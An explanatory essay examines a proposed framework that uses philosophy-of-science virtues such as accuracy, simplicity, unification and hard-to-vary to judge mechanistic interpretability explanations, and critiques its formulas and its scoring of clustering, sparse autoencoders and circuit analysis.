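# Explanatory virtues as criteria for judging mechanistic interpretability explanations

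## What problem does the framework address, and what counts as an explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal workings of trained neural networks to find causal explanations of the networks' behaviour. They have many ways of producing such explanations but no agreed way of judging them. In May 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed in *Evaluating Explanations* that the criteria come from the philosophy of science, where philosophers have long debated what makes one theory better than another. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework defines properties such as accuracy, simplicity, unification and falsifiability, and includes a rubric for scoring interpretability methods against them.

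A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers set during training, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer for a particular input. Anyone with the weights can compute every activation exactly, but millions of numbers do not by themselves explain how the network does its job. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something in the input, such as a car window in a photograph, and *circuits*, which are parts of the computation that they think carry out a particular task. They test their claims with *interventions*, in which they change something inside the network and observe the output. In *ablation*, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero. In *patching*, they replace activations with ones recorded on another input. If the network recognises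 cars just as well after researchers ablate a supposed car-window feature, that feature probably contributed little to recognising cars.

Sometimes more than one explanation passes these tests. Two research groups studying the same algebraic task proposed incompatible mechanisms, though each looked sound. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), used networks small enough to enumerate every candidate. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also reports alternative sufficient groups of neurons in pre-trained language models, more often when the model's confidence in its answer is low. Plausible explanations can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite three studies from 2021 to 2024 of explanations that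 proved misleading, and warn that some explanations may be complete confabulations. They argue that without shared criteria, researchers either suspend judgement or rely on taste.

### Four conditions of entry

The framework ranks only *valid* explanations. To be valid, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The companion paper *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) develops these conditions.

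A model-level explanation concerns only the neural network. Strictly speaking, a language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The product that people use is a larger system that also includes a procedure for picking tokens and often other tools and models. Someone who explains an answer by reading the system's written chain of thought is explaining the system, so the explanation does not count as model-level. The authors admit that this boundary is an accident of the field's history. Its drawback is that where many models interact, a valid explanation of one may reveal little about what the whole system will do.

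An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it is a causal explanation but not an ontic one, because the aether doesn't exist. The framework's machine learning example of this failure is a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples. The account relies on the "efficiency" of competing circuits, which is a hypothesised measure and not a part of the network.

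A causal-mechanistic explanation runs step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Shark attacks predict ice cream sales but don't explain them, because hot weather drives both. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" also fails, because it cites a law without giving a mechanism. A valid explanation would say that heated atoms vibrate harder and their average spacing grows. Under the framework, a law can support a mechanistic explanation but not replace it, even though appeal to general laws is one of the listed virtues.

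A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" makes none.

The authors say that work that fails the test may well be useful, even though they don't call it mechanistic. Their examples are chain-of-thought work and concept-based interpretability, which they class as not causal-mechanistic.

### The explanation inside the network

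The entry test assumes that a network contains something for an explanation to be right about. The companion paper defends this assumption, which it calls the Explanatory View. It opposes the view that a network is a black box that extrapolates from its training data, with outputs like an oracle's prophecies, which people may trust because of the oracle's record but which come without reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from generalisation. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make data compressible. For example, one equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions over an hour. On this account, training leaves similarly compressed structure in the network, and the computation that uses it is already an implicit explanation of the network's answers. They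 call the idealised version of this explanation, stated in terms of what the network has learned, the *ur-explanation*. They concede that it may be uninteresting, since some networks memorise and others rely on a collection of faulty heuristics.

An explanation can fail in a way that no test of outputs would detect. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. *Explanatory faithfulness* is how closely the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer match the activations that the network computes there, for inputs from the relevant distribution. For example, two programs may both sort a list of names correctly, one by swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list and merging the halves. A description of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second but not explanatorily faithful. The framework's example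 of success is a 2023 account by Nanda and colleagues of a network that does modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. Other published explanations match less well layer by layer, and the network's performance changes noticeably when researchers replace the part being explained with the explanation.

The framework also includes the claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique, but the support for this is thin. The appendix cited for it lists uniqueness among its conclusions, but no step in the argument rules out a second candidate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption of one true decomposition. It compares networks to living things, which biologists describe as ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the mechanism. On this view, the best way to divide a network into parts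 depends on whether one wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. The companion paper partly agrees, since it says that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. Both positions can be true if a network has one ur-explanation and many useful summaries of it, but then matching the ur-explanation is not enough to decide which summary to prefer.

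### A valid explanation that explains nothing

For any network *f* and input *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*, we can explain the output by listing every arithmetical operation that leads from *x* to *y*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this computational trace the *straightforward explanation* and point out that it is a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. It is valid because it concerns only the model, refers only to real weights and activations, has no gaps, and can be checked by anyone. It is also perfectly faithful by the layer-by-layer definition, since its intermediate values are the network's own activations. The same case appears in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), where any circuit trivially counts as an interpretation of itself, which the paper concedes is "not very useful".

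The two authors assess the trace against all their virtues. Because it represents the model completely, it passes on consistency, falsifiability and the virtues that concern how closely and how riskily an explanation predicts data. But it is not simple, because it is no shorter than the original weights, and it does not connect observations, because each input gets a separate trace. It also draws on no background theory or general law. They judge it easy to vary, because a small change to a single weight usually leaves performance unchanged, and unfruitful, because it yields no novel predictions.

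That last verdict is doubtful. If the explanation is the trace on one input, it predicts nothing about the next input, but then it is hardly a complete representation of the model. If the explanation is the whole network, rerun on each input, it predicts every future output perfectly, which meets the authors' definition of fruitfulness as success on data that were not available when the explanation was made. The case against the trace therefore rests mostly on simplicity. The authors rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, and name simplicity as the one the trace lacks. The strength of their case depends largely on whether simplicity is a reason to believe an explanation or only makes it more appealing.

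### Do virtues indicate truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the word *virtue* for a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. An *explanatory value* is a property that researchers reward, whether or not it is linked to truth. If researchers favoured explanations that produce attractive diagrams, that property would be a value, but it would be a virtue only if such explanations were also right more often. The framework is meant to align the field's values with the virtues. There is evidence that the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes a 2007 experiment by Lombrozo in which people chose between one disease and a pair of diseases as the cause of a patient's symptoms. Most preferred the single disease until the experimenter described the pair as ten times more likely.

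*Evaluating Explanations* offers little argument of its own that its explanatory virtues indicate truth. It refers readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler's book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018), which takes a side in an old dispute over whether such virtues do. Several theories can fit the same observations but differ about what explains them. Scientific realists choose among them using virtues such as simplicity and unifying power. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), held that these virtues are pragmatic, meaning that they are good reasons to work with a theory but not evidence that it is true about what nobody can observe. He called it "surely absurd" to think the world more likely to be simple than complicated. In his view, science aims only for theories that are right about observable things.

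A later paper by van Fraassen points out that a theory can never be more likely to be true than a part of it, so getting more information from a theory means accepting a greater risk of error. This matters for the framework because it counts precision and falsifiability as virtues. Frost-Arnold (2018), in a review of *Theoretical Virtues in Science*, suggests that Schindler's argument for realism leaves out testability because a theory that rules out more possibilities is less likely to be true, other things being equal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that a risky prediction gives us reason to believe a theory once it has come true. But then the evidence is the prediction's success, and precision alone does not meet their definition of a virtue.

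One of Schindler's two main defenses of the other virtues is historical. When Mendeleev proposed the periodic law, the accepted atomic weight of uranium was 120, but the law required 240. Mendeleev kept the law and rejected the measurement, which Schindler reads as a rational choice of unifying power over fit with the data. Frost-Arnold objects that Mendeleev thought the data were mistaken, so he never set fit aside. Frost-Arnold then offers a revised argument that seems stronger than the original: only evidence can justify doubting evidence, so if unifying power justified doubting a measurement, unifying power is evidence.

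Schindler's central argument relies on agreement among scientists. Suppose each scientist who endorses a theory for its virtues is at least somewhat more likely to endorse it if it is true than if it is false, and that the scientists judge independently. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the theory is true. If each multiplies them by 1.5, eighteen endorsements would raise the theory's probability from one in a thousand to more than one half. Nyrup, in another review of *Theoretical Virtues in Science*, disputes the independence assumption. He compares scientists who consult the same few virtues to people who consult slightly different barometers. If air pressure is only a moderate guide to the weather, even a thousand barometers do not make a forecast near-certain. The argument also applies poorly to interpretability, because it depends on wide agreement about a theory that has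 all the virtues, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi want criteria for cases where researchers disagree.

Schindler's view of fruitfulness also fits poorly with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's. They define fruitfulness as successful new prediction and place it among their three most important virtues. According to the book's publisher, Cambridge University Press, Schindler finds little justification for realists' focus on predicting new phenomena. Nyrup reports that Schindler analyses fruitfulness, or fertility, as the ability to absorb anomalies without ad hoc repairs.

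Their own defence, in the companion paper, is the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous. According to this argument, a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. They apply it first to neural networks, which predict new data extraordinarily well, so their internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of those networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as genuine representations under intervention, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

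Van Fraassen replied to Putnam's version that theories compete and the unsuccessful ones die out, so the success of the survivors needs no further explanation. The reply fits networks well, since training alters weights until the predictions are good. Schindler thinks the no-miracles argument ignores base rates. If one candidate explanation in a hundred is faithful, faithful ones always pass a test, and unfaithful ones pass five times in a hundred, then only about one in six of those that pass is faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this objection and cite a 2016 formalisation by Dawid and Hartmann that avoids the base-rate fallacy. They also concede that the statistical tests researchers now run on circuits may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

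Interpretability researchers can read and alter any activation in a network, so they can check much of what a mechanistic explanation asserts without relying on its virtues. Physicists cannot open an electron in the same way. Simplicity matters for choosing among the explanations that survive these checks, and van Fraassen's remark about the world has less force when the choice concerns a trained network. If networks generalise by compressing their data, as the Explanatory View holds, then preferring compressed explanations assumes something about how training works, and experiments can provide evidence for or against that assumption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts the virtues in roughly this modest role, as restrictions on which explanations to consider or as prior probabilities over them. Simplicity would be a poor guide to a network that runs on a bag of heuristics,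 because the simpler of two explanations may well be false.

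## What are the virtues, and how are they measured?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their virtues from four accounts of good explanation: a Bayesian one, Thomas Kuhn's, David Deutsch's, and one centred on general laws. They give most of the virtues a formula so that different researchers will reach the same verdict on the same explanation. Their scoring rubric is in words, and for most virtues it grades a method on whether it considers the virtue well, partly or poorly. Some of the formulas don't measure what the words describe.

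### The Bayesian virtues

In Bayesian reasoning, an explanation assigns a probability to every possible set of observations. After seeing some data, we judge how far to believe the explanation by multiplying its *prior* (its probability given background knowledge) by the probability it assigned to that data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this second probability the explanation's *accuracy*.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, wanted to know why people prefer some explanations to others. They took the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns multiplication into addition, and split the logarithm of accuracy into two parts:

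log P(x∣E) = Σ log P(xᵢ∣E) + log [ P(x∣E) / ∏ P(xᵢ∣E) ]

Here E is the explanation, x is all the data and xᵢ is a single observation. The sum over single observations is *descriptiveness*, or how well E predicts each observation alone. The remainder is *co-explanation*, or how much better E predicts the observations together than one at a time. Separate accounts of electricity and magnetism may describe each of them well, but the theory of electromagnetism also co-explains them, since it lets us predict facts about one from facts about the other.

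Suppose that someone makes *n* observations, each of which can be 0 or 1, and all of them come out 1. According to explanation A, a common cause makes them all 1 or all 0, each with probability 1/2. According to explanation B, each observation is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. These are the scores for two observations, with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit:

| | A (common cause) | B (independent) |
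|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Log accuracy | −1 | −0.30 |
| Descriptiveness | −2 | −0.30 |
| Co-explanation | 1 | 0 |

B fits better at this stage. But A's accuracy stays at 0.5 however many 1s arrive, while B's falls by 10% with each one, to 0.531 after six and 0.478 after seven. From the seventh observation on, A is also more accurate, and its co-explanation, *n* − 1 bits, keeps growing. Priors can delay the switch, so someone who initially thinks B is twice as probable as A should not prefer A until the fourteenth observation.

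Co-explanation is already part of accuracy, so anyone who counts both counts the joint fit twice. At *n* = 2, adding co-explanation to log accuracy gives A a total of 0 and B −0.30, which puts A ahead even though B made the data more probable. Wojtowicz and DeDeo warn about errors of this kind, saying that someone who overvalues co-explanation relative to descriptiveness will overgeneralise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade accuracy, descriptiveness and co-explanation separately, so a reader who added up the grades would make the same mistake.

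The split also depends on how people record the data. If we replace the second observation in the example with a note of whether it matched the first, neither explanation changes, and their accuracies are still 0.5 and 0.81. But B now has 0.13 bits of co-explanation, and A has none, because it makes a match certain whatever the first observation was. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point about doctors who might record temperature minus blood oxygenation instead of temperature. Interpretability researchers make this choice when they describe a layer by its individual neurons or by features that combine many neurons.

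A more practical difficulty is that many explanations of networks do not include probabilities. If an explanation predicts each output with certainty and gets 99 out of 100 right, it assigns zero probability to the data as a whole, so its accuracy under the formula is zero. To avoid this, researchers have to assume an error rate for the explanation or use another measure of fit.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo define *precision*, *power* and *unification* as the average log accuracy, descriptiveness and co-explanation, respectively, that an explanation would have if it were true. All three can be calculated before anyone has seen the data. "Dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall", because it rules out more. For two observations, A has a precision of −1, a power of −2 and a unification of 1, while B has a precision of −0.94, a power of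 −0.94 and a unification of 0.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe precision in nearly the same words, as expected log-likelihood "conditional on the explanation being true". Their formula, however, averages over "the set of possible observational data", regardless of the explanation. If all four outcomes of two observations count equally, A scores minus infinity, because it gives the mixed outcomes zero probability, and B scores −3.47. The explanation that makes every outcome equally likely gets the best possible score, −2, although it is the vaguest of all. Unification has the same problem. A scores minus infinity there too, although its whole content is that the observations go together. If the average instead runs over the data that the world produces, the formula measures expected fit, which nobody can assess without knowing something about the data. The verbal definition is evidently the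 intended one, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo's formula is the one that matches it.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo think more precision is not always better. Precise explanations are easier to refute and to learn from experience, but the world may be less predictable than they imply. They point out that the statistical principle of maximum entropy favours the least precise explanation, because that explanation assumes the least.

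### Kuhn's criteria and the kinds of simplicity

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt all five but change several.

For Kuhn, a consistent theory agrees with itself and with other accepted theories. Neither Ptolemy's nor Copernicus's astronomy contradicted itself, but a moving Earth conflicted with the accepted explanations of how stones fall and water pumps work, so consistency favoured Ptolemy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require only that an explanation not imply a contradiction, and they account for background theory in the prior. Their rubric also tests whether a method gives the same explanation when rerun, but a method could pass that test while producing the same self-contradictory explanation every time.

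The formula for *fruitfulness*, or success on new data, is P(x_I∣E), where x_I stands for those data. The example is general relativity, which Einstein used to predict that the sun would bend starlight, as Arthur Eddington observed in 1919. Under the rubric, a method gets the top grade only if it rewards explanations that succeed even on adversarially chosen test data. It gets a partial grade if it rewards success on new data from the same source as the old. Kuhn's criterion is broader, since he also calls a theory fruitful if it reveals unnoticed relationships among known phenomena. Discovering that two familiar behaviours of a network share a circuit would count as fruitful for Kuhn, but it would count under the formula only if it also improved predictions.

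The formula also doesn't specify whether an explanation may use the earlier data. Given an earlier run of 1s, A assigns a probability of 1 to the next observation being 1, but without that run it assigns only 1/2. B assigns 0.9 in both cases, so which explanation is more fruitful depends on whether the earlier data may be used.

Kuhn describes a simple theory as one that brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated, which is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call unification. They measure *simplicity* in three other ways, and lower is better for each. *Parsimony* is the number of entities in the explanation. They admit that this number depends on what someone decides to count as an entity, and that an intricate entity counts the same as a trivial one. *Conciseness* is the length of the explanation in bits, given a shared background theory, so it depends on what the readers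 already know. *Complexity*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. For example, the first million binary digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can print them, even though they take a million bits to write out.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That is a contradiction, because only programs longer than a billion bits can print such a string. Researchers can compress an explanation as far as they know how, but this gives only an upper limit on its complexity, and comparing the upper limits of two explanations does not establish which is simpler.

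Which theory counts as simpler can also depend on how simplicity is measured. Kuhn points out that calculating a planet's position took about as much work in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's. But to account for the rough features of planetary motion, such as the planets' occasional backward movement, Copernicus needed only one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. The number of circles mattered to Kepler and Galileo, but professional astronomers spent their time calculating positions and would more naturally have compared the work involved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same pair of theories to illustrate Occam's razor, but their Copernican planets move in ellipses, which was Kepler's improvement. According to Kuhn, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it. The version with ellipses is therefore a poor illustration of simplicity, because it is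 also more accurate.

### Falsifiable and hard to vary

Karl Popper used testability to distinguish scientific theories from unscientific ones. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues that testability is not enough, since a prophet who predicts that the sun will go out next Tuesday also has a testable theory. Deutsch's main example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Persephone must visit Hades, god of the underworld, once a year, and her mother Demeter's sadness while she is away makes the world cold. This myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. It is also false, since Australia has its summer during the Greek winter.

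The myth's deeper fault is that its details have almost nothing to do with winter. Deutsch invents a version that fits the same facts, in which Persephone escapes and returns every spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his caverns, which pushes hot air up into the human world. If the Greeks had learned that Australia's seasons are the reverse of theirs, they could have changed the myth so that Demeter's sadness drives the warmth away from her and into the southern hemisphere.

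The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere receives sunlight more directly for half of the year. This explanation is *hard to vary*, because each detail is needed to account for the seasons. The moon could not replace the sun in it, because the moon's position does not repeat once a year. If both hemispheres had turned out to have the same seasons at the same time, no small change could have saved the explanation. People can also check parts of it separately, such as that surfaces tilted away from a heat source warm up less and that a spinning sphere keeps pointing in the same direction. It also explains the midnight sun near the poles, which the people who first thought of it may not have known about.

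Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc is accuracy and k is a measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of hv, meaning that a few edits to its symbols cannot raise hv. The formula handles patches well. Deutsch imagines an ancient astronomer who accepts the tilt theory for the known world but adds that everywhere else the seasons keep the same dates. The patched theory fits all the astronomer's evidence just as well but is longer, so hv falls.

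However, the formula only requires a local maximum, so an explanation passes whether every small change lowers hv by a thousandth of a bit or ruins the explanation. Under the rubric, a method gets the top grade for checking that small modifications cause "significant performance degradation", and in the prose the modified explanation should do worse on new data. The formula includes neither the size of the loss nor new data. The gap between hv(E) and the highest hv among nearby alternatives would be closer to what the authors describe.

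Ties between an explanation and its variants cause another problem. Deutsch calls "Demeter did it" a very simple explanation that is easy to vary. Replacing Demeter with Freyr, the Norse god of spring, doesn't change its accuracy and barely changes its length. If a local maximum may tie with its neighbours, "Demeter did it" could count as hard to vary. But if ties are ruled out, the tilt theory doesn't count as hard to vary either, because someone could replace a word in it with a synonym of the same length.

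The formula also makes this virtue depend heavily on simplicity. If each extra bit of complexity halves an explanation's prior, hv is the logarithm of its Bayesian posterior probability, up to a constant. An explanation is then hard to vary when it is more probable than any nearby alternative. A commenter on *the worldview of david deutsch*, a LessWrong post, likewise reads Deutsch's criterion as a form of Occam's razor that favours explanations with no redundant parts. But Deutsch rejects the general rule of seeking the simplest explanation, giving "Demeter did it" as a counterexample.

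In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a measure of ad-hocness based on Schindler's work. When someone adds a hypothesis H to rescue an explanation E from awkward data, the measure is P(H) − P(H∣E, background theory), and higher is worse. It gives a positive score to repairs that the existing theory makes less likely. But an ad hoc repair usually has no connection with the existing theory, so the theory doesn't change the probability of H and the repair scores zero.

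### Appeal to laws

The last virtue comes from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which holds that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first and widens the tube. It rises because the mercury, once heated, expands more than the glass did. One can deduce both the drop and the rise from laws about how heat spreads and how the two materials expand, together with facts about the thermometer and the water. Laws can be explained in the same way, as when physicists deduce the law of refraction from the wave theory of light.

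Hempel and Oppenheim require that the event follow logically from the premises, and that the premises be testable, be true, and include laws that the deduction needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for much less. They call an explanation *nomological* if it "appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks". They give no formula for this, so it remains a matter of judgement. They also do not require that the explanation need the law, so it could earn credit for citing a law that adds nothing. For example, a description of a circuit could include the fact that a language model's output probabilities sum to one, which does not help anyone understand the circuit. The rubric partly corrects this, since a method can earn the top grade by reusing laws in several parts of a theory.

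A law must also be more than an accidental pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example that every member of a certain school board in 1964 might have been bald without this being a law. Laws and accidents can be hard to tell apart in neural networks. A pattern that appears in ten language models might come from the way networks learn, or only from the models' similar training text.

### Weighing virtues that conflict

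Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no numerical weights, even for the three virtues they rank highest. Where accuracy and simplicity conflict, they recommend aiming for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of explanations for which no rival is better on one virtue without being worse on the other. This rules out some explanations but gives no way to choose among the rest.

Kuhn thought that no shared list of criteria could make that choice for everyone. For example, the oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Each was more accurate in its own area, and chemists could disagree about which area mattered more without breaking any rule of science. Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that dividing a vague criterion into clearer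 ones makes the weighing harder, because the parts need weights too. The framework has this problem because it divides simplicity into three kinds.

Okasha also argues that the problem may be worse than Kuhn thought, and treats each virtue as a voter who ranks the theories. Suppose that the framework's three top virtues rank explanations X, Y and Z as follows:

| Virtue | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
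| Simplicity | X | Y | Z |
| Fruitfulness | Y | Z | X |
| Hard to vary | Z | X | Y |

Suppose theory X beats Y on two of three virtues, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A majority vote among the virtues then produces a cycle with no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every method of combining rankings breaks at least one of four modest conditions. The method must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how the voters rank those two, and not let one voter always prevail. If the theorem applies to choosing between theories, there is no acceptable rule for combining rankings by virtue, whereas Kuhn thought there were too many. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* responds to Okasha by drawing on Kuhn's claims about the subjective side of scientists' judgement.

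Okasha finds a more promising solution in the work of another economist, Amartya Sen, who used more information than rankings provide. A consistent rule becomes possible if scores measure how much better one theory is than another and if scores on different virtues are comparable. Bayesian reasoning has this advantage, because a bit of prior probability and a bit of accuracy affect the final result equally. The rubric's grades lack it, because nothing fixes how much simplicity is worth a given amount of lawfulness. Even agreed weights would not settle every case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

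Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weigh the virtues according to their goals, which fits their view that the best explanation depends partly on its user. In the companion paper, they point out that someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a more detailed explanation than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly. They think even the choice of fidelity measure depends on the user's values.

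This fits badly with their definition of a virtue as a sign of truth, because an engineer's need for a guarantee does not make any explanation more likely to be true. The two ideas are compatible if the user's goals determine what to explain and in how much detail, and the virtues then help choose among explanations at that level. But then the goals should not change how much each virtue counts as evidence.

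## How do current methods score on the virtues?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade four methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and compact proofs. Their rubric has fourteen rows, which cover the virtues and the requirement that explanations be causal-mechanistic. Each row has three grades, except falsifiability, which has no middle grade.

The grades reflect how well a method rewards each virtue, so a particular explanation can be better or worse than its method's grade. For example, circuit analysis scores badly on unification, but it led to the discovery of *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text and contribute to many tasks. Readers therefore can't use the grades to choose between two explanations from the same method.

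Ayonrinde and Jaburi scored the four methods themselves. Ayonrinde had co-written work on one of them, sparse autoencoders, and Jaburi on another, compact proofs. They conclude that current methods generally pursue accuracy and falsifiability but often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. All four methods take some account of simplicity, but each measures it differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider which measure to use an open problem.

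### Clustering and sparse autoencoders

In clustering, researchers sort a network's inputs or activations into groups and use the network's output on one typical member to predict its output on the rest. Using fewer groups makes the explanation simpler but usually less accurate. Anyone can test the predictions, so the explanation is falsifiable, though outliers may make it unreliable on new data. It does not describe how the network gets from input to output, so it is not causal-mechanistic. Clustering does not produce valid explanations under the framework's entry conditions, and it is useful here mainly as a baseline.

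A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers judge it by how closely the sum matches the original activations and by *sparsity* (how few features are active at once). Sparsity counts entities, so it is a form of parsimony, which gets only the middle grade for simplicity.

Taken to the extreme, sparsity rewards a useless explanation. An SAE with a separate feature for every possible activation would need only one active feature at a time, but it would be a lookup table. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed minimising description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to send someone the activations in terms of features. An approximate upper limit is

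bits = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for the strength of each, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to pick out one feature from a dictionary of D. With B at 7, the formula gives these costs for activations in GPT-2, an early language model:

| Description | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no dictionary | 768 | none | 5,376 |
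| An existing SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the lookup table, apparently because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them. If they are added, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also omits the size of the dictionary, which would be enormous for the lookup table. But the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

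Sparsity also encourages *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose that concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE with one feature for each has 0.2 active features on average. If it instead has separate features for A alone, B alone and both together, the average falls to 0.19, so sparsity favours the split. But the split increases the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input, if each feature is coded separately. If A and B instead occur together in 8% of inputs, the split reduces the description length to 0.69 bits.

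Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE learned features that resembled whole digits, and the least sparse SAE learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

The 2024 paper does not establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that description length solved the problems of unwanted feature splitting, choosing a dictionary size, and the lack of a unique explanation for SAEs. Its evidence is the two-concept model, the digits and the bit counts, and it says only that description length can reduce splitting. The scoring table also puts both kinds of SAE in one column, although the rubric grades description length higher than sparsity on simplicity.

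Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit SAEs with falsifiability, success on new data and some co-explanation, since one dictionary has to account for all the activations in a layer. Their main worry is that SAE explanations are easy to vary. A feature can help reconstruct the activations but have almost no effect on what the network does next, and researchers could then change its value without worsening the explanation of the network's behaviour. Researchers also enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear reason. Description length limits the size of the dictionary but doesn't ensure that the features matter to the network's output.

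*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) is more critical. It rates SAEs, attention maps, probes and concept bottleneck models on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three standards. SAEs get "maybe" for falsifiability and predictability and fail on reproducibility. In one case the paper cites, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

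Their doubts about falsifiability come from three problems that often arise when researchers alter a feature: several behaviours change at once, the same alteration works on some inputs but not others, and several different features seem to control one behaviour. The first two problems suggest that many claims about features are false, which is possible only if the claims are falsifiable. The third does make claims harder to falsify, because a researcher whose feature fails a test can switch to another that fits. Deutsch would call such an explanation easy to vary, so the two papers agree more on this point than their grades suggest.

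### Circuits

A circuit explanation matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model. Suppose someone thinks a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The simpler model then has a variable for the intermediate sum, and the explanation specifies which neurons hold it. If researchers set those neurons to the values they have when the first two numbers add up to 7, the network should output 7 plus the third number. The theory of *causal abstraction* requires interventions on the network to have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the simpler model, which makes circuit explanations highly falsifiable.

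Researchers also judge circuits by three criteria from Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-2 Small. Let F be performance on the task, M the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without a set of components K.

- *Faithfulness*, in the behavioural sense: F(C) is close to F(M).
- *Completeness*: for every set K of the circuit's components, F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K).
- *Minimality*: for every component v in the circuit, there is a set K of other components such that removing v as well as K makes a large difference to F.

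The tests use the sets K because networks often contain backup components. Suppose two components do the same job and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but not complete, because removing that component disables the circuit, while the full model still works using the other. If the circuit includes both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removed only one component at a time would wrongly count each as unnecessary. The minimality test avoids this mistake by removing one component when the other has already been removed.

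Fully checking completeness is rarely practical, because a circuit with 30 components has more than a billion subsets. Programs that search for circuits automatically, such as ACDC, therefore find only approximate solutions. The three criteria also conflict, and sometimes no circuit satisfies them all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present completeness and minimality as ways to encourage simplicity. Completeness often makes explanations less simple, because it requires researchers to add backup components. Minimality excludes idle components but sets no limit on the number of working ones, so if every component of a network contributes to a task, the whole network is a minimal circuit for it.

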